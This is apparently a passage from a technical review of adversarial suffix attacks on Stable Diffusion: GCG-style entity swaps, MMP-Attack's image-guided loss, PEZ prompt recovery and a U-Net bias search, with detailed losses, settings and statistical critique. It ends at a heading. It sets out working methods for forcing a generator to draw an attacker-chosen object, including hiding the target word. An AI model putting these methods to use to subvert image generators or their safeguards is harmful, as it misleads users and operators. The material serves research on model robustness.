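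The query-free attack needed only a small change to perform a swap with little compute. Its objective could already move a prompt away from the source, but it had no target to move towards. Shahgir and colleagues added one in December 2023, and a month later *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) presented another gradient-based method for producing a chosen object.

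## December 2023: the top-k search applied to Stable Diffusion, step by step

Shahgir and colleagues turned the query-free attack into an entity swap by adding a target to its objective. Like GCG, they used gradients to shortlist tokens and then tested the candidates exactly. They wrote two versions of the search, one that changes a single token in each candidate suffix, as GCG does, and one that can change several.

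### The entity-swap score

Let x be the source prompt followed by the current suffix, and let H(x) be its text embedding, with all 77 hidden states joined end to end into one long vector. The score is

S(x) = w_t · cos(H(target), H(x)) − w_s · cos(H(source), H(x))

The first term raises the score as x gets closer to the target prompt, and the second lowers it as x gets closer to the source prompt. The weights w_t and w_s balance the two terms, and Shahgir and colleagues set both to 1 when they swapped objects. One sentence in the main text of their paper reverses the source and target labels, but the appendix gives the correct direction. The loss is −S, so lowering it raises the score.

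In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the human prompt was at (1, 0), the robot prompt was at (0, 1), and a suffix moved the human prompt to (3, 4). The human prompt alone scores 0 − 1 = −1. With the suffix it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the robot prompt scores 1 − 0 = 1. A score above zero means x is closer in direction to the target than to the source.

If two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, the source prompt scores −0.1 and the target prompt scores 0.1. The range depends on the pair, so a score of 0.05 could be good for one pair and poor for another.

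The target prompt doesn't have the highest possible score. Let t and s be the target and source embeddings, both scaled to length 1. With equal weights, the score is the dot product of t − s with the direction of H(x), so it is highest when H(x) points along t − s. In the two-number example, t − s is (−1, 1), and a prompt whose embedding points in that direction would score about 1.41. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.45, more than four times the target prompt's score of 0.1. Possibly no real suffix can reach these values, but the search will move towards them if it can.

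The subtraction also cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, so nothing in the score keeps "dancing in the rain" in the picture. The causal mask probably does more to preserve the scene, because it prevents the suffix from changing the hidden states of the original words.

### Changing one token per candidate

Shahgir and colleagues' first version, Single Token Perturbation, is GCG with the entity-swap score in place of the original loss. Their main comparison used a five-token suffix (m = 5), shortlists of five tokens (k = 5), 512 candidates per step (B = 512), and 100 steps per run (T = 100).

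At each step, the program uses the gradient to shortlist five replacement tokens for each of the five suffix positions. It makes 512 copies of the current prompt, replaces one random suffix token in each copy with a token from that position's list, and keeps the copy with the highest exact score as the new current prompt. After 100 steps, it has scored 51,200 candidates and returns the current prompt.

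### Changing several tokens per candidate

Multiple Token Perturbation differs only in how it makes the copies. The program goes through the five positions in each copy and decides at random whether to replace each one. The probability of replacement, ε, starts at 1 and falls as the run goes on. After step t, the program sets it to

ε = max(0.25, 1 − t/T)

With 100 steps, ε falls by 0.01 per step until it reaches 0.25, where it stays for the last 25 steps. Every copy therefore gets five new tokens in the first step, while the average copy gets 1.25 in each of the last 25.

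Shahgir and colleagues based this schedule on exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where a program tries many options before it refines the best ones. The early steps explore very widely. At step 2, ε is 0.99 and about 95% of the copies still replace all five tokens, so the suffix chosen at step 1 matters mostly because the program computes the next shortlists from it. The search starts to build on a good suffix only later, once most copies keep some of its tokens.

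The table shows how the batch changes during a run. Shahgir and colleagues didn't publish these figures, which follow from the settings if no current token is on its own shortlist. The last two columns are averages.

| Step | ε | Tokens replaced per copy | Unchanged copies out of 512 | Different prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 | About 470 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.5 | About 490 |
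| 51 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 16 | About 390 |
| 76 to 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 121 | About 180 |

### How much of the batch is repetition

The single-token version, by contrast, allows only 25 substitutions, because there are five positions with five listed tokens each. The program draws 512 times from those 25, so it tests each one about 20 times. The encoder gives a substitution the same score every time, so about 487 of the 512 tests are redundant.

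When the program replaces all five tokens, it has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to draw from, and most of its 512 draws are different. Adding up the different prompts at each step, the multiple-token version tests roughly 35,000 over a whole run, compared with at most 2,500 for the single-token version, with the same amount of computation.

The repetition also removes nearly all the randomness from the single-token search. The chance that 512 draws miss a particular substitution is (24/25)⁵¹², or less than one in a billion, so the program tests all 25 at practically every step and takes the best. Two runs that start from the same suffix should therefore end with the same suffix. Shahgir and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times per pair of prompts, but their pseudocode doesn't specify the first five suffix tokens. If these were always the same, the ten single-token runs would have repeated one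 another.

All of this depends on what k = 5 means. In the paper's descriptions of the algorithms, k is the size of the shortlist, but in an appendix it is the number of suffix tokens, also set to 5. The list of settings gives k alongside B and T, the algorithm's other parameters, so shortlist size is the natural reading. But Shahariar and colleagues, who included one of the same researchers, wrote that they followed this setup and then used shortlists of 256 tokens.

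The amount of repetition changes a lot with the size of the shortlist. These are the average numbers of different prompts in a batch of 512 for a five-token suffix:

| Tokens per shortlist | Possible single substitutions | Different prompts, one token replaced | Different prompts, all five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | About 470 |
| 100 | 500 | About 320 | 512 |
| 256 | 1,280 | About 420 | 512 |

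If the real shortlist had 256 tokens, the single-token version wasted less than a fifth of its tests, and the two versions were much more evenly matched.

### When the score can fall

Like GCG, neither algorithm deliberately includes the current prompt in the batch, so the score can fall from one step to the next. The pseudocode also doesn't store the best suffix found so far; it returns the last prompt.

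The multiple-token version mostly avoids this problem because a batch usually contains an unchanged copy of the current prompt, and the best score then can't be lower than the current one. A copy stays unchanged when the program leaves all five positions alone, which happens with probability (1 − ε)⁵. At ε = 0.25 this is about 24%, so a batch has around 121 unchanged copies, and the chance of having none is practically zero.

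The protection starts well before the last 25 steps. At step 41, ε is 0.6 and a batch has about five unchanged copies on average, so the chance of having none is about 0.5%. Before that, the score can fall freely. This is reasonable while the search is exploring, but a run could find an excellent suffix at step 15, lose it, and end up with a worse one.

The single-token version has no such protection, because it always draws a replacement token. The current prompt can enter the batch only if one of its suffix tokens is on the shortlist for its own position and the program happens to replace that token with itself. Otherwise the program must change a token, even when all 25 substitutions make the score worse.

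With a shortlist of five, the search could get stuck in a loop. If it reaches a suffix that beats all its alternatives, it still has to move to the best of them, and at the next step it may move straight back. Because each step depends only on the current suffix and the program tests practically every substitution, the search would then alternate between those two suffixes until the run ends. Which one it returned would depend on whether the number of remaining steps was odd or even. Nobody has reported whether this happened in the experiments, but it would be easy to check from the scores at each step.

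### Testing the reported advantage

Shahgir and colleagues compared the single-token and multiple-token versions of the algorithm on 100 pairs of prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They made ten attacks per pair with each version and generated five images per attack. They counted an attack as successful if an image classifier matched at least three of the five images to the target prompt. The multiple-token version succeeded in 26.4% of its 1,000 attacks and the single-token version in 24.4%. They concluded that changing several tokens works better and used the multiple-token version for all their later experiments.

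The difference is 20 successes out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n attacks each, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.264 × 0.736/1,000 + 0.244 × 0.756/1,000) ≈ 0.019

The multiple-token version's advantage is therefore 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 5.8 points, so the data are consistent with a clear advantage for the multiple-token version, no difference, or a small advantage for the single-token version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time. A two-point gap would be twice its standard error with nearly four times as many attacks.

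This calculation is rough because it treats all the attacks as independent. They were ten attempts at each of 100 pairs, and some pairs were much easier than others. Both algorithms attacked the same pairs, so comparing them within each pair would remove some of this variation and might give a smaller error. But if the single-token runs repeated one another, those 1,000 attacks contain much less information than 1,000 independent attacks would. A better estimate would need the single-token success rate for each pair, which the published results don't include.

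The multiple-token version succeeded in 21.8% of attacks on the same pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Changing the model affected the success rate more than twice as much as changing the algorithm did.

### Why changing several tokens might help

If the advantage is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Shahgir and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's text encoder, which they think behaves like a bag of words. They take a 2022 study of vision-language models by Yuksekgonul and colleagues to mean that CLIP is largely insensitive to the order of words and the relations between them. Suppose that replacing either of two suffix tokens would help. In a language model, making the second replacement might spoil the first because the meaning of each token depends heavily on its neighbours. In a bag of words, their contributions add up, so a search can make both changes in one step and reach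 a good suffix sooner.

A bag of words doesn't guarantee this, however, because cosine similarity is not linear even if the encoder is. In the earlier example where two embeddings were added together, either swap alone reached a perfect score and both together overshot it. The tokens in real suffixes also seem to interact, since adding "E" to Zhuang and colleagues' bicycle prompt had little effect without the other four characters.

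Shahgir and colleagues also mention that CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the language models that GCG first attacked. The larger vocabulary allows about nine times as many five-token suffixes. This might make any search harder, but it applies equally to both algorithms and doesn't clearly favour either.

The rival explanation is that the multiple-token version tests more distinct prompts, whatever the encoder. If each shortlist has five tokens, the single-token version runs out of new prompts after 25 tests, while the multiple-token version can use most of its budget. Even in the last 25 steps, when the multiple-token version replaces the fewest tokens, an average of about 200 of its 512 copies have exactly one token replaced, enough to try nearly all 25 single substitutions. It also tries more than 100 different pairs of substitutions and keeps the current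 prompt in the batch. It should therefore do at least as well as the single-token version on any encoder, not just CLIP, whether or not the encoder resembles a bag of words.

In an earlier version of the paper, Shahgir and colleagues wrote that the single-token search might do just as well with unlimited computing power. With shortlists of five, a larger batch wouldn't help, because the program already tests every substitution. Longer shortlists could help, as could several runs from different starting suffixes. Testing each of the 25 substitutions once, rather than repeatedly, would allow about 1,800 steps instead of 100 for the same computation, even counting the extra backward passes, or about 18 separate runs of 100 steps each.

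As further support, Shahgir and colleagues note that a genetic algorithm worked well in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. Genetic algorithms also tend to change several tokens at once, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare theirs with a version limited to one change at a time. Its success therefore shows that changing several tokens can work, but not that it works better than changing one at a time.

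A fairly simple experiment would help to separate the explanations. Both algorithms would use shortlists of about 100 tokens, so that a batch of 512 could cover 500 single substitutions once each, and both would keep the current prompt. If the explanation is CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour, the multiple-token version should still reach a high score in fewer steps. Shahgir and colleagues say that it converges faster, but their evidence is the success rate after 100 steps, and two searches can reach the same final success rate at quite different speeds.

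### The effects of k, B, T and m

Nobody has published a controlled test of these four settings for entity swaps, so the best guide is how the algorithms work.

A longer shortlist (a larger k) makes the search less dependent on the gradient's exact ranking. This seems useful, because a list of five would miss most of the helpful swaps that Cardoso and colleagues found scattered over 1,024 ranks. But a longer list also makes a given batch less likely to include the best swaps, which tend to be near the top. With k = 256 and one replacement per copy, for example, a particular swap on the list has about a one in three chance of being among the 512 draws, whereas with k = 5 it is almost certain to be tested.

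The batch accounts for almost all of the computation, so a larger B is only worthwhile with a longer shortlist or several replacements per copy.

In the multiple-token version, the replacement probability depends on t/T, so changing the number of steps T also changes the exploration schedule. If T is doubled to 200, ε reaches 0.25 after 150 steps instead of 75, so only some of the extra steps go to refinement. Someone who wanted only more refinement would have to keep the original schedule and then continue at 0.25.

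The suffix length m limits how far the search can push the embedding towards the target. Shahgir and colleagues used five tokens in all their experiments, but they also tried removing tokens from two finished suffixes. Two tokens, "chained porsche", were enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car. Turning a guitar in a music store into a piano required all five tokens of "serendipity upright three bank piano".

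The second result shows only that this particular suffix fails when shortened, so a different four-token suffix might still work. The search chose the five tokens to work together, and removing one may break a combination that a search for four tokens would never have used. Finding the shortest suffix for a pair would require a new search at each length.

Longer suffixes would also make the refinement coarser under the same schedule. With ten tokens, an average copy in the last quarter of the run would have 2.5 tokens replaced instead of 1.25. Only about 6% of copies would stay unchanged, but that is still about 29 per batch, enough to keep the score from falling. A lower minimum for ε would make the refinement finer.

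In their follow-up experiments, Shahariar and colleagues changed both k and m, using shortlists of 256 and ten suffix tokens. They kept the 512 candidates and 100 steps but replaced several tokens per candidate. The 65% success rate they reported for nouns is not directly comparable with the earlier 26.4%, because they attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1, used different prompts, and judged the images with a CLIP score.

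They also made five attacks on each pair of prompts and counted the pair as a success if any of the five worked. This change alone could explain the increase. If every attack had an independent 26.4% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.736⁵). The figure for the original experiment would be lower, because attempts on a hard pair tend to fail together. Even so, the 65% is not evidence that longer suffixes or shortlists work better.

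### Restricting which tokens the search can use

Shahgir and colleagues let the attacker control which words appear in the suffix by specifying a set of permitted tokens. After the backward pass, the program sets the gradient of the loss to infinity for every other token. Because a larger gradient predicts a higher loss, these tokens rank last and stay off every shortlist, provided that at least k tokens are permitted. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

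The search can exclude the target word, although it then tends to find synonyms or spell the word in pieces. It can also use only single ASCII characters, which imitates Zhuang and colleagues' five-character attack. Since there are fewer than 100 printable characters, this reduces the number of possible suffixes from 3 × 10²³ to roughly ten billion.

The example of the bee and the leaf showed that these suffixes could remove part of a scene but not replace it with something the attacker chose. Using Stable Diffusion 1.4, Shahgir and colleagues added "| 5 m? 4" to the prompt "a snake and a young man", which removed the young man from the image. Adding "| 6 s $ 4" to a prompt for a bumblebee on a flower removed the flower.

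The two tasks used different scores. For the removals, w_t was set to 0, which leaves only the penalty for similarity to the source prompt. Almost any disturbance will lower that similarity, so there are many ways to succeed. As written, this score doesn't single out the young man, so the search could just as well have removed the snake.

A swap has to move the embedding toward the target, which is much harder to do by accident than moving it away from the source. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, with the source at (1, 0, 0) and the target at (0, 1, 0). A suffix that changes only the third number might move the prompt to (1, 0, 1). Its similarity to the source falls from 1 to about 0.71, which is good progress for a removal, but its similarity to the target is still 0.

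The swap score rises here too, from −1 to about −0.71, even though the embedding contains no more of the target than before. A stronger disturbance would bring the score closer to 0 but never above it, because a positive score requires the prompt to be more similar to the target than to the source. An ASCII-only search could therefore make steady progress at first and then stall, without the target ever appearing in the picture. A token such as "robot" can raise the score further because CLIP has learned the word's meaning from captions. A single "$" or "6" has appeared in captions of all sorts of pictures, so it probably isn't associated with any one object.

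Still, single characters can sometimes add an object. Zhuang and colleagues' five characters turned the bicycle into a robot, but that probably depended on a lucky match between "wall" in the prompt and "E" in the suffix. An attacker who wants to add a leaf can't count on a similar match. Shahgir and colleagues don't report a success rate for ASCII-only swaps, so it isn't clear how often a chosen object might appear this way.

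## 2024 onward: what the loss should measure

Prompts with similar embeddings often produce different pictures. "A cat is sitting on a bench in a park" and "a dog is sitting on a bench in a park" differ by one word, so their embeddings are close, but the pictures show different animals. A search that uses only the text encoder can therefore find a suffix that brings a prompt's embedding closer to the target's without changing the object in the picture.

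Since 2024, researchers have tried losses that use a different part of the encoder's output, compare it with an image instead of a prompt, or measure what happens inside the U-Net. Yang and colleagues' MMP-Attack had a much higher success rate than a version of GCG, but it changed the search as well as the loss, so it's hard to tell which change mattered.

### All the hidden states or only one

The entity-swap score that Shahgir and colleagues used joins all 77 hidden states into one long vector, so its cosine compares each position in one prompt with the same position in the other. The score therefore depends on the order of the hidden states. Suppose one prompt had only two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another had the same two in reverse. The joined vectors would be (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0 even though the two prompts have the same hidden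 states.

Every suffix causes a mismatch like this. At positions 7 to 11, the score compares the hidden states of a five-token suffix with those of the end token and padding in "a robot dancing in the rain". The end-token and padding states contain information about the robot, but they probably also contain whatever distinguishes an end token from a word, which a suffix token can't easily match.

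If all the hidden states had the same length, the cosine of the joined vectors would be the average of the 77 separate cosines. The positions would then contribute as follows:

| Positions | Contents | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Start token and original words, which the suffix can't change | 9% |
| 7 to 11 | Suffix | 6% |
| 12 | End token | 1% |
| 13 to 76 | Padding | 83% |

The score can be very high without any change to the original words. Suppose the states at positions 2 to 6, from "human" onwards, have a similarity of 0.8 to their counterparts in the robot prompt, and a suffix makes every later position match perfectly. The average similarity is then (72 + 5 × 0.8) / 77 ≈ 0.99. The U-Net still receives the original state for "human" at every denoising step, so the image may still show a human.

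Padding's large share of the score could also be a problem. Padding seems to influence the picture much less in version 2 than in 1.4, and Shahgir and colleagues ran their main comparison on version 2.1, so most of their score may have come from positions that hardly affect the image. The score can still be useful, because the padding states depend on the words before them and can indicate whether the whole prompt has moved towards the target.

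The alternative is a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt. CLIP makes it by projecting the hidden state at the end token into the space shared by text and images. The loss can use the end token wherever it falls, so adding a suffix doesn't misalign anything. But a pooled embedding leaves out the other 76 states, including the one for "human".

Yang and colleagues use the pooled embedding, and describe image generation as if the U-Net received only this vector instead of all 77 hidden states. This simplification may work reasonably well, since the end token's state alone can produce a picture similar to the full prompt's. Neither group compared joined and pooled embeddings using the same search, so their results don't show which guides it better. The clearest advantage of the pooled embedding is that a loss can compare it directly with an image.

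### Do prompts group by subject?

Yang and colleagues chose to use images because of a test with 400 prompts. They asked ChatGPT for 100 sentence templates, such as "a {noun} is peeking out from behind a curtain", and filled each one in turn with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person". They then generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and plotted the CLIP embeddings of the prompts and the images separately, using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that near neighbours mostly stay together.

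The four subjects were mixed together in the plot of the prompts but formed separate clusters in the plot of the pictures. Distances between 12 of the prompts showed a similar pattern, with pictures of the same subject much closer together than pictures of different subjects. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder representing every word in a sentence, while the image encoder mostly represents the main object.

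This shows that distance between text embeddings is a poor measure of whether two prompts have the same subject. It doesn't show that the subject is missing from the text embedding. Suppose two numbers represent each prompt, and the template has a large effect on one while the subject has a small effect on the other:

| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Cat on a bench | (10, 1) |
| Dog on a bench | (10, 0) |
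| Cat behind a curtain | (0, 1) |
| Dog behind a curtain | (0, 0) |

The prompt about a cat on the bench is 1 away from the prompt about a dog on the bench but 10 away from the other cat prompt. On a plot, these prompts would cluster by template, even though the second coordinate separates the cats from the dogs perfectly.

The entity-swap score uses this kind of difference, because its subtraction cancels most of the template that the source and target prompts share. Yang and colleagues' evidence therefore counts more against losses that only pull a prompt towards a target prompt than against the entity-swap score. It also supports their own loss only indirectly, because the plots compare prompts with prompts and pictures with pictures, while the loss compares a prompt with a picture.

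### MMP-Attack's loss

The name stands for multi-modal priors, because the loss uses both text and an image. Let v be the pooled embedding of the source prompt with the suffix. Let v_image be the CLIP embedding of a reference picture of the target object, and v_text the pooled embedding of "a photo of t", where t is the object's name. The loss is

L = −cos(v, v_image) − λ cos(v, v_text)

The weight λ, 0.1 by default, sets how much the text target counts. The attacker needs CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder, but doesn't have to generate any images during the search. One reference picture for each target object is enough.

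Unlike the entity-swap score, this loss has no term that pushes the prompt away from the source. It also has nothing to preserve the rest of the scene. If the reference picture shows a robot in a factory, some of the factory might appear along with the robot. Yang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens, because they tested replacing one object with another in source prompts like "a photo of car", which had no scene to preserve.

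### Searching between the tokens

GCG always moves from one real token to another. MMP-Attack instead keeps a continuous vector for each suffix position, and each step works like this:

1. Replace each continuous vector with the nearest token embedding.
2. Run the encoder on the source prompt followed by these tokens, and compute the loss.
3. If the loss is the lowest so far, save the vectors.
4. Compute the gradient at the token embeddings, and use it to move the continuous vectors.

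The program repeats this 10,000 times and returns the tokens for the best vectors it saved, so it can't lose a good suffix late in the run, which can happen with Shahgir and colleagues' pseudocode.

The difficulty is in step 4. A tiny change to a continuous vector usually leaves the nearest token the same, so the true derivative of the replacement step is zero almost everywhere. MMP-Attack gets around this with a straight-through gradient, which treats that derivative as 1. If z is the continuous vector and e is the nearest token embedding, the program computes

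Proj(z) = z + sg(e − z)

The function sg returns its input unchanged, but the program treats its derivative as zero. The result is exactly e, so the encoder always receives a real token, while the gradient passes to z unchanged.

For example, suppose the only two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and z starts at 0.2. The nearest token is 0. If the gradient there is −1 and the step size is 0.1, z moves to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6, where the nearest token becomes 1. The search changes the token only after several steps in the same direction. The gradient can still be misleading, because it describes the loss near token 0, and the program doesn't compute the loss at token 1 before switching to it. If the switch raises the loss, a later gradient may push z back.

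Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with hundreds of forward passes for GCG. Yang and colleagues report that a full run took about six minutes on one graphics card.

They also restricted the vocabulary to whole English words and removed the 20 tokens most similar to the target, including the target word itself. They measured similarity with the encoder's token embeddings, which produced some odd exclusions. For "bird", the removed tokens included "phone" and "knowledge" as well as "birds" and "eagle".

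### How often it replaced the object

The main experiment used five objects: a car, a dog, a person, a bird and a knife. These gave 20 ordered source-target pairs. For each pair, Yang and colleagues searched for one four-token suffix and used it to generate 100 images, for a total of 2,000. A separate object detector, whose mistakes the search could not exploit, then checked whether the source object had disappeared and whether the target was present.

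They compared MMP-Attack with random tokens, Zhuang and colleagues' genetic algorithm and a version of GCG, after adapting the last two to aim for a chosen object. These are the percentages of images that met each condition:

| Model | Method | Source gone | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| | Genetic algorithm | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
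| | GCG | 49.9% | 51.0% | 43.2% |
| | MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Random tokens | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| | Genetic algorithm | 18.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| | GCG | 47.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| | MMP-Attack | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

The last column is a success rate for images, so it can't be compared directly with Shahgir and colleagues' 26.4%, which is the share of suffixes that worked in at least three of five images. Their prompts also described whole scenes, which probably made the original object harder to replace.

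The 2,000 images came from only 20 suffixes per method, so they contain less information than 2,000 separate attacks would. The difference between MMP-Attack and GCG is still too large to dismiss as chance. In the worst case, where every suffix either always works or never works, the standard error of the difference on version 1.4 is about 14 percentage points. The observed difference is 38.6 points, more than two and a half times that. On version 2.1, the difference is more than four times its worst-case standard error.

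The table also shows how the attacks failed. On version 1.4, about 42% of the images from GCG's suffixes still showed the source object but not the target, and only 8% showed both. For MMP-Attack, the figures were about 3% and 5%. In most of GCG's failures, then, the suffix had little visible effect on the object.

This could have happened because the loss was at fault and GCG found suffixes with a good text score that didn't change the picture, or because the search was at fault and may have failed to find suffixes with a good score. The final loss values would help distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only the image results.

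### Was it the loss or the search?

MMP-Attack differs from the GCG baseline in at least its loss, search method and starting tokens. By default, it starts every suffix position with the permitted token most similar to the target word. When the target is "dog", this gives the search a large head start even without the word "dog" itself.

Yang and colleagues tested two other starting points on version 1.4. With random tokens, the source object disappeared in 84.1% of images and the target appeared in 82.0%, so at least 66.1% (84.1 + 82.0 − 100) met both conditions. That is still far above GCG's 43.2%. The starting tokens helped, but they can't explain most of the difference.

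Starting with end tokens worked worst, with the two figures at 82.2% and 78.3%. End tokens weren't in the restricted vocabulary, so the program immediately replaced them with words whose embeddings were far away. Yang and colleagues think this made the early gradients inaccurate, because the program computed them at one point and applied them at a distant one.

The best evidence that the loss matters comes from their tests of λ, which tried eight values from 0 to 1 with the same search. Very small values gave results similar to λ = 0, where the loss uses only the reference image. Success increased up to λ = 0.1 and then fell rapidly as the text target got more weight, which suggests that GCG's purely text-based loss put it at a disadvantage.

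Yang and colleagues conclude that the image plays the more prominent role, which seems right for their experiments. But the best value of λ doesn't mean that the image is ten times as important as the text, because that value also depends on how easily the search can change each cosine. If the text term responds more strongly to a change of token, for instance, it needs a smaller weight to have the same influence.

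Lack of computation probably doesn't explain GCG's result. It ran for 1,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes, twice as long as MMP-Attack. But Yang and colleagues don't list its shortlist size or number of candidates per step, or say whether it used the same restricted vocabulary. The comparison with the genetic algorithm was less even, because the algorithm got 10,000 forward passes to match MMP-Attack's 10,000 steps, each of which also includes a backward pass.

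Two of the four combinations of loss and search are missing. These are the results for version 1.4:

| Search | Text target only | Mostly image target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.2% | Not tested |
| Continuous vectors | Not tested | 81.8% |

If GCG with the image target did nearly as well as MMP-Attack, the loss would explain most of the gain. If GCG stayed near 43%, the search method would explain most of it.

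### A better score and a worse picture

Some evidence about the search method comes from prompt recovery, the task of finding a prompt that reproduces a given picture. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared several searches that all maximised the CLIP similarity between a prompt and an image, including GCG and PEZ. PEZ adjusts continuous vectors and replaces them with the nearest tokens, in almost the same way as MMP-Attack. For the target pictures, they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate ten from each of 100 prompts.

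GCG reached a higher CLIP similarity than PEZ, but PEZ's prompts produced pictures more like the originals and took much less time to find. GCG made most of its progress in the first 25 of its 3,000 steps and then barely improved, while PEZ improved slowly for longer. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ searches more widely and that its weight decay, which keeps the continuous vectors from growing too large, may make it less likely to rely on a few unusual keywords. For a picture of a goblin, GCG's 20 tokens included the name of a *Dungeons & Dragons* web series and the fragment "goog", while PEZ's included "goofy", "smiling", "scary" and "orc".

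This suggests that part of MMP-Attack's gain could have come from its search. It also helps explain why PEZ did worse than GCG on language models in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, which ranked searches by the lowest loss each reached. GCG also reached a lower loss in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and PEZ did better only when they compared the pictures. But prompt recovery has no original object to override, so the same might not be true of entity swaps.

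In the same comparison, the prompts from every optimiser had a higher CLIP similarity to the pictures than the prompts that had actually produced them. BLIP-2, an ordinary image-captioning model, scored lower than any of the optimisers, but its captions produced pictures closer to the originals than even PEZ's prompts did. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor proxy for the relationship between prompts and generated images. A better search won't fix this problem. Comparing a prompt with an image instead of another prompt may improve the loss, but a search can still raise the score without improving the picture.

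GCG works with an image target without modification. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to recover prompts of four lengths for two pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. For one picture, the five-token prompt was "tiny cup floating cat dragon", with a CLIP similarity of 0.508, and a 20-token prompt reached 0.627. Longer prompts usually scored higher, although for the other picture 15 tokens did slightly worse than ten.

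Ben-Tov and Sharif give only a two-picture demonstration, without a success rate. But their software includes GCG, PEZ, losses that compare embeddings, and a way to combine weighted losses, so someone could use it to fill in the missing combinations for MMP-Attack with little new code.

### Measuring what the U-Net does

A loss can also measure how the U-Net responds to a prompt, which avoids the need to generate a whole picture. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of loss to find ordinary-sounding prompts that don't mention gender but lead to pictures of mostly men or mostly women. For example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

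Their method uses simple classifiers that estimate a person's gender from the activations in the U-Net's middle layer. A language model proposes ways to continue a prompt s, and the search looks for the highest value of

J(s) = log P(s) + λ log((p₁ + … + p_K) / K)

Here P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and this term keeps the wording natural. Each p is the classifier's estimate for a different random starting noise, and K is 10 by default. The weight λ controls the classifier's influence, which is not its role in MMP-Attack.

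To save time, the program prepares ten half-denoised latents once and reuses them. Each candidate prompt then needs one U-Net step per latent, or ten steps in total, instead of the 500 needed to generate ten images at 50 steps each. A search takes about 20,000 U-Net passes, or 2.4 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the language model alone produced 69% men. Searching for male-biased prompts with a high λ raised this to 91%, and searching for female-biased ones raised the share of women from 27% to 66%. These figures exclude prompts that revealed the gender.

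The main search uses no gradients, but Plitsis and colleagues also tested a version of PEZ that inserts tokens near the end of a prompt. This version backpropagates from the classifier through one U-Net step and the text encoder. At least 93% of its prompts in the gender experiments revealed the intended gender, so it was little use for finding hidden biases. Revealing the target would matter much less in an entity swap, where a suffix that contains the word "robot" can still succeed.

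For an entity swap, someone would have to train a classifier to recognise a robot and a human instead of a person's gender. The attacker would also need access to the U-Net's activations, which grey-box access doesn't provide. Testing every candidate with the U-Net would take much longer than using the text encoder alone. At the speed Plitsis and colleagues report, running ten U-Net steps for each of the 51,200 candidates in one of Shahgir and colleagues' runs would take about an hour. A search could instead use the text encoder to score all 512 candidates at each search step, then test only the best 20 with the U-Net. Over 100 search steps, this would take 20,000 U-Net passes, the same as one of Plitsis and colleagues' searches.

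It isn't clear how well this approach would work on newer generators. On Flux, the search raised the share of men from 55% to at most 68%, while asking the language model for subtly male-biased prompts raised it to 81%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the search reached 71% and the request reached 79%. Plitsis and colleagues used only one latent per prompt for these models to save compute, so the classifier's estimates were probably much noisier than in their main experiments.

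## Why a swap can work in one direction and fail in the other

Shahgir and colleagues added suffixes to "a horse swimming in a lake" and got a swan in nine of ten attempts. When they started with the swan prompt and aimed for a horse, all ten attempts failed. The two prompts differ by one word, and the search, its settings and the generator (Stable Diffusion 2.1) were the same both times.

The score function gives its two terms equal weight and treats the two directions alike, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The difference must come from the suffixes the search can find, the way the generator responds to them, or the way the experimenters judge the pictures. Shahgir and colleagues attribute it to the model's bias towards certain objects in certain scenes, and they tried to use that bias to predict which swaps would work.

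### The prompt pairs

The first set of prompts, HQ-Pairs, was written by hand. It has 50 pairs of prompts, and attacking each pair in both directions gives 100 source-target pairs. The two prompts in a pair had to differ by exactly one noun and produce clearly different pictures, and Stable Diffusion had to be able to draw both reliably. "A person in a park" and "a man in a park" would not qualify, because the pictures could look the same.

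Hand-picked prompts might have produced the result by accident, so the researchers also built a larger set, COCO-Pairs. They took 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and discarded the long ones. A program found the first noun in each remaining caption, and a language model filled in a different noun. After filtering out synonyms and nouns that are hard to picture, they had 2,093 pairs. They sampled 500 of these and used both directions, which gave 1,000 swaps. The filters missed some bad pairs, including one that replaces "herd of zebras" with "images of zebras".

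They attacked every source-target pair with the multiple-token search. As in their comparison of the two algorithms, they ran ten attacks per pair, generated five images per attack and used majority rule.

### Checking the classifier

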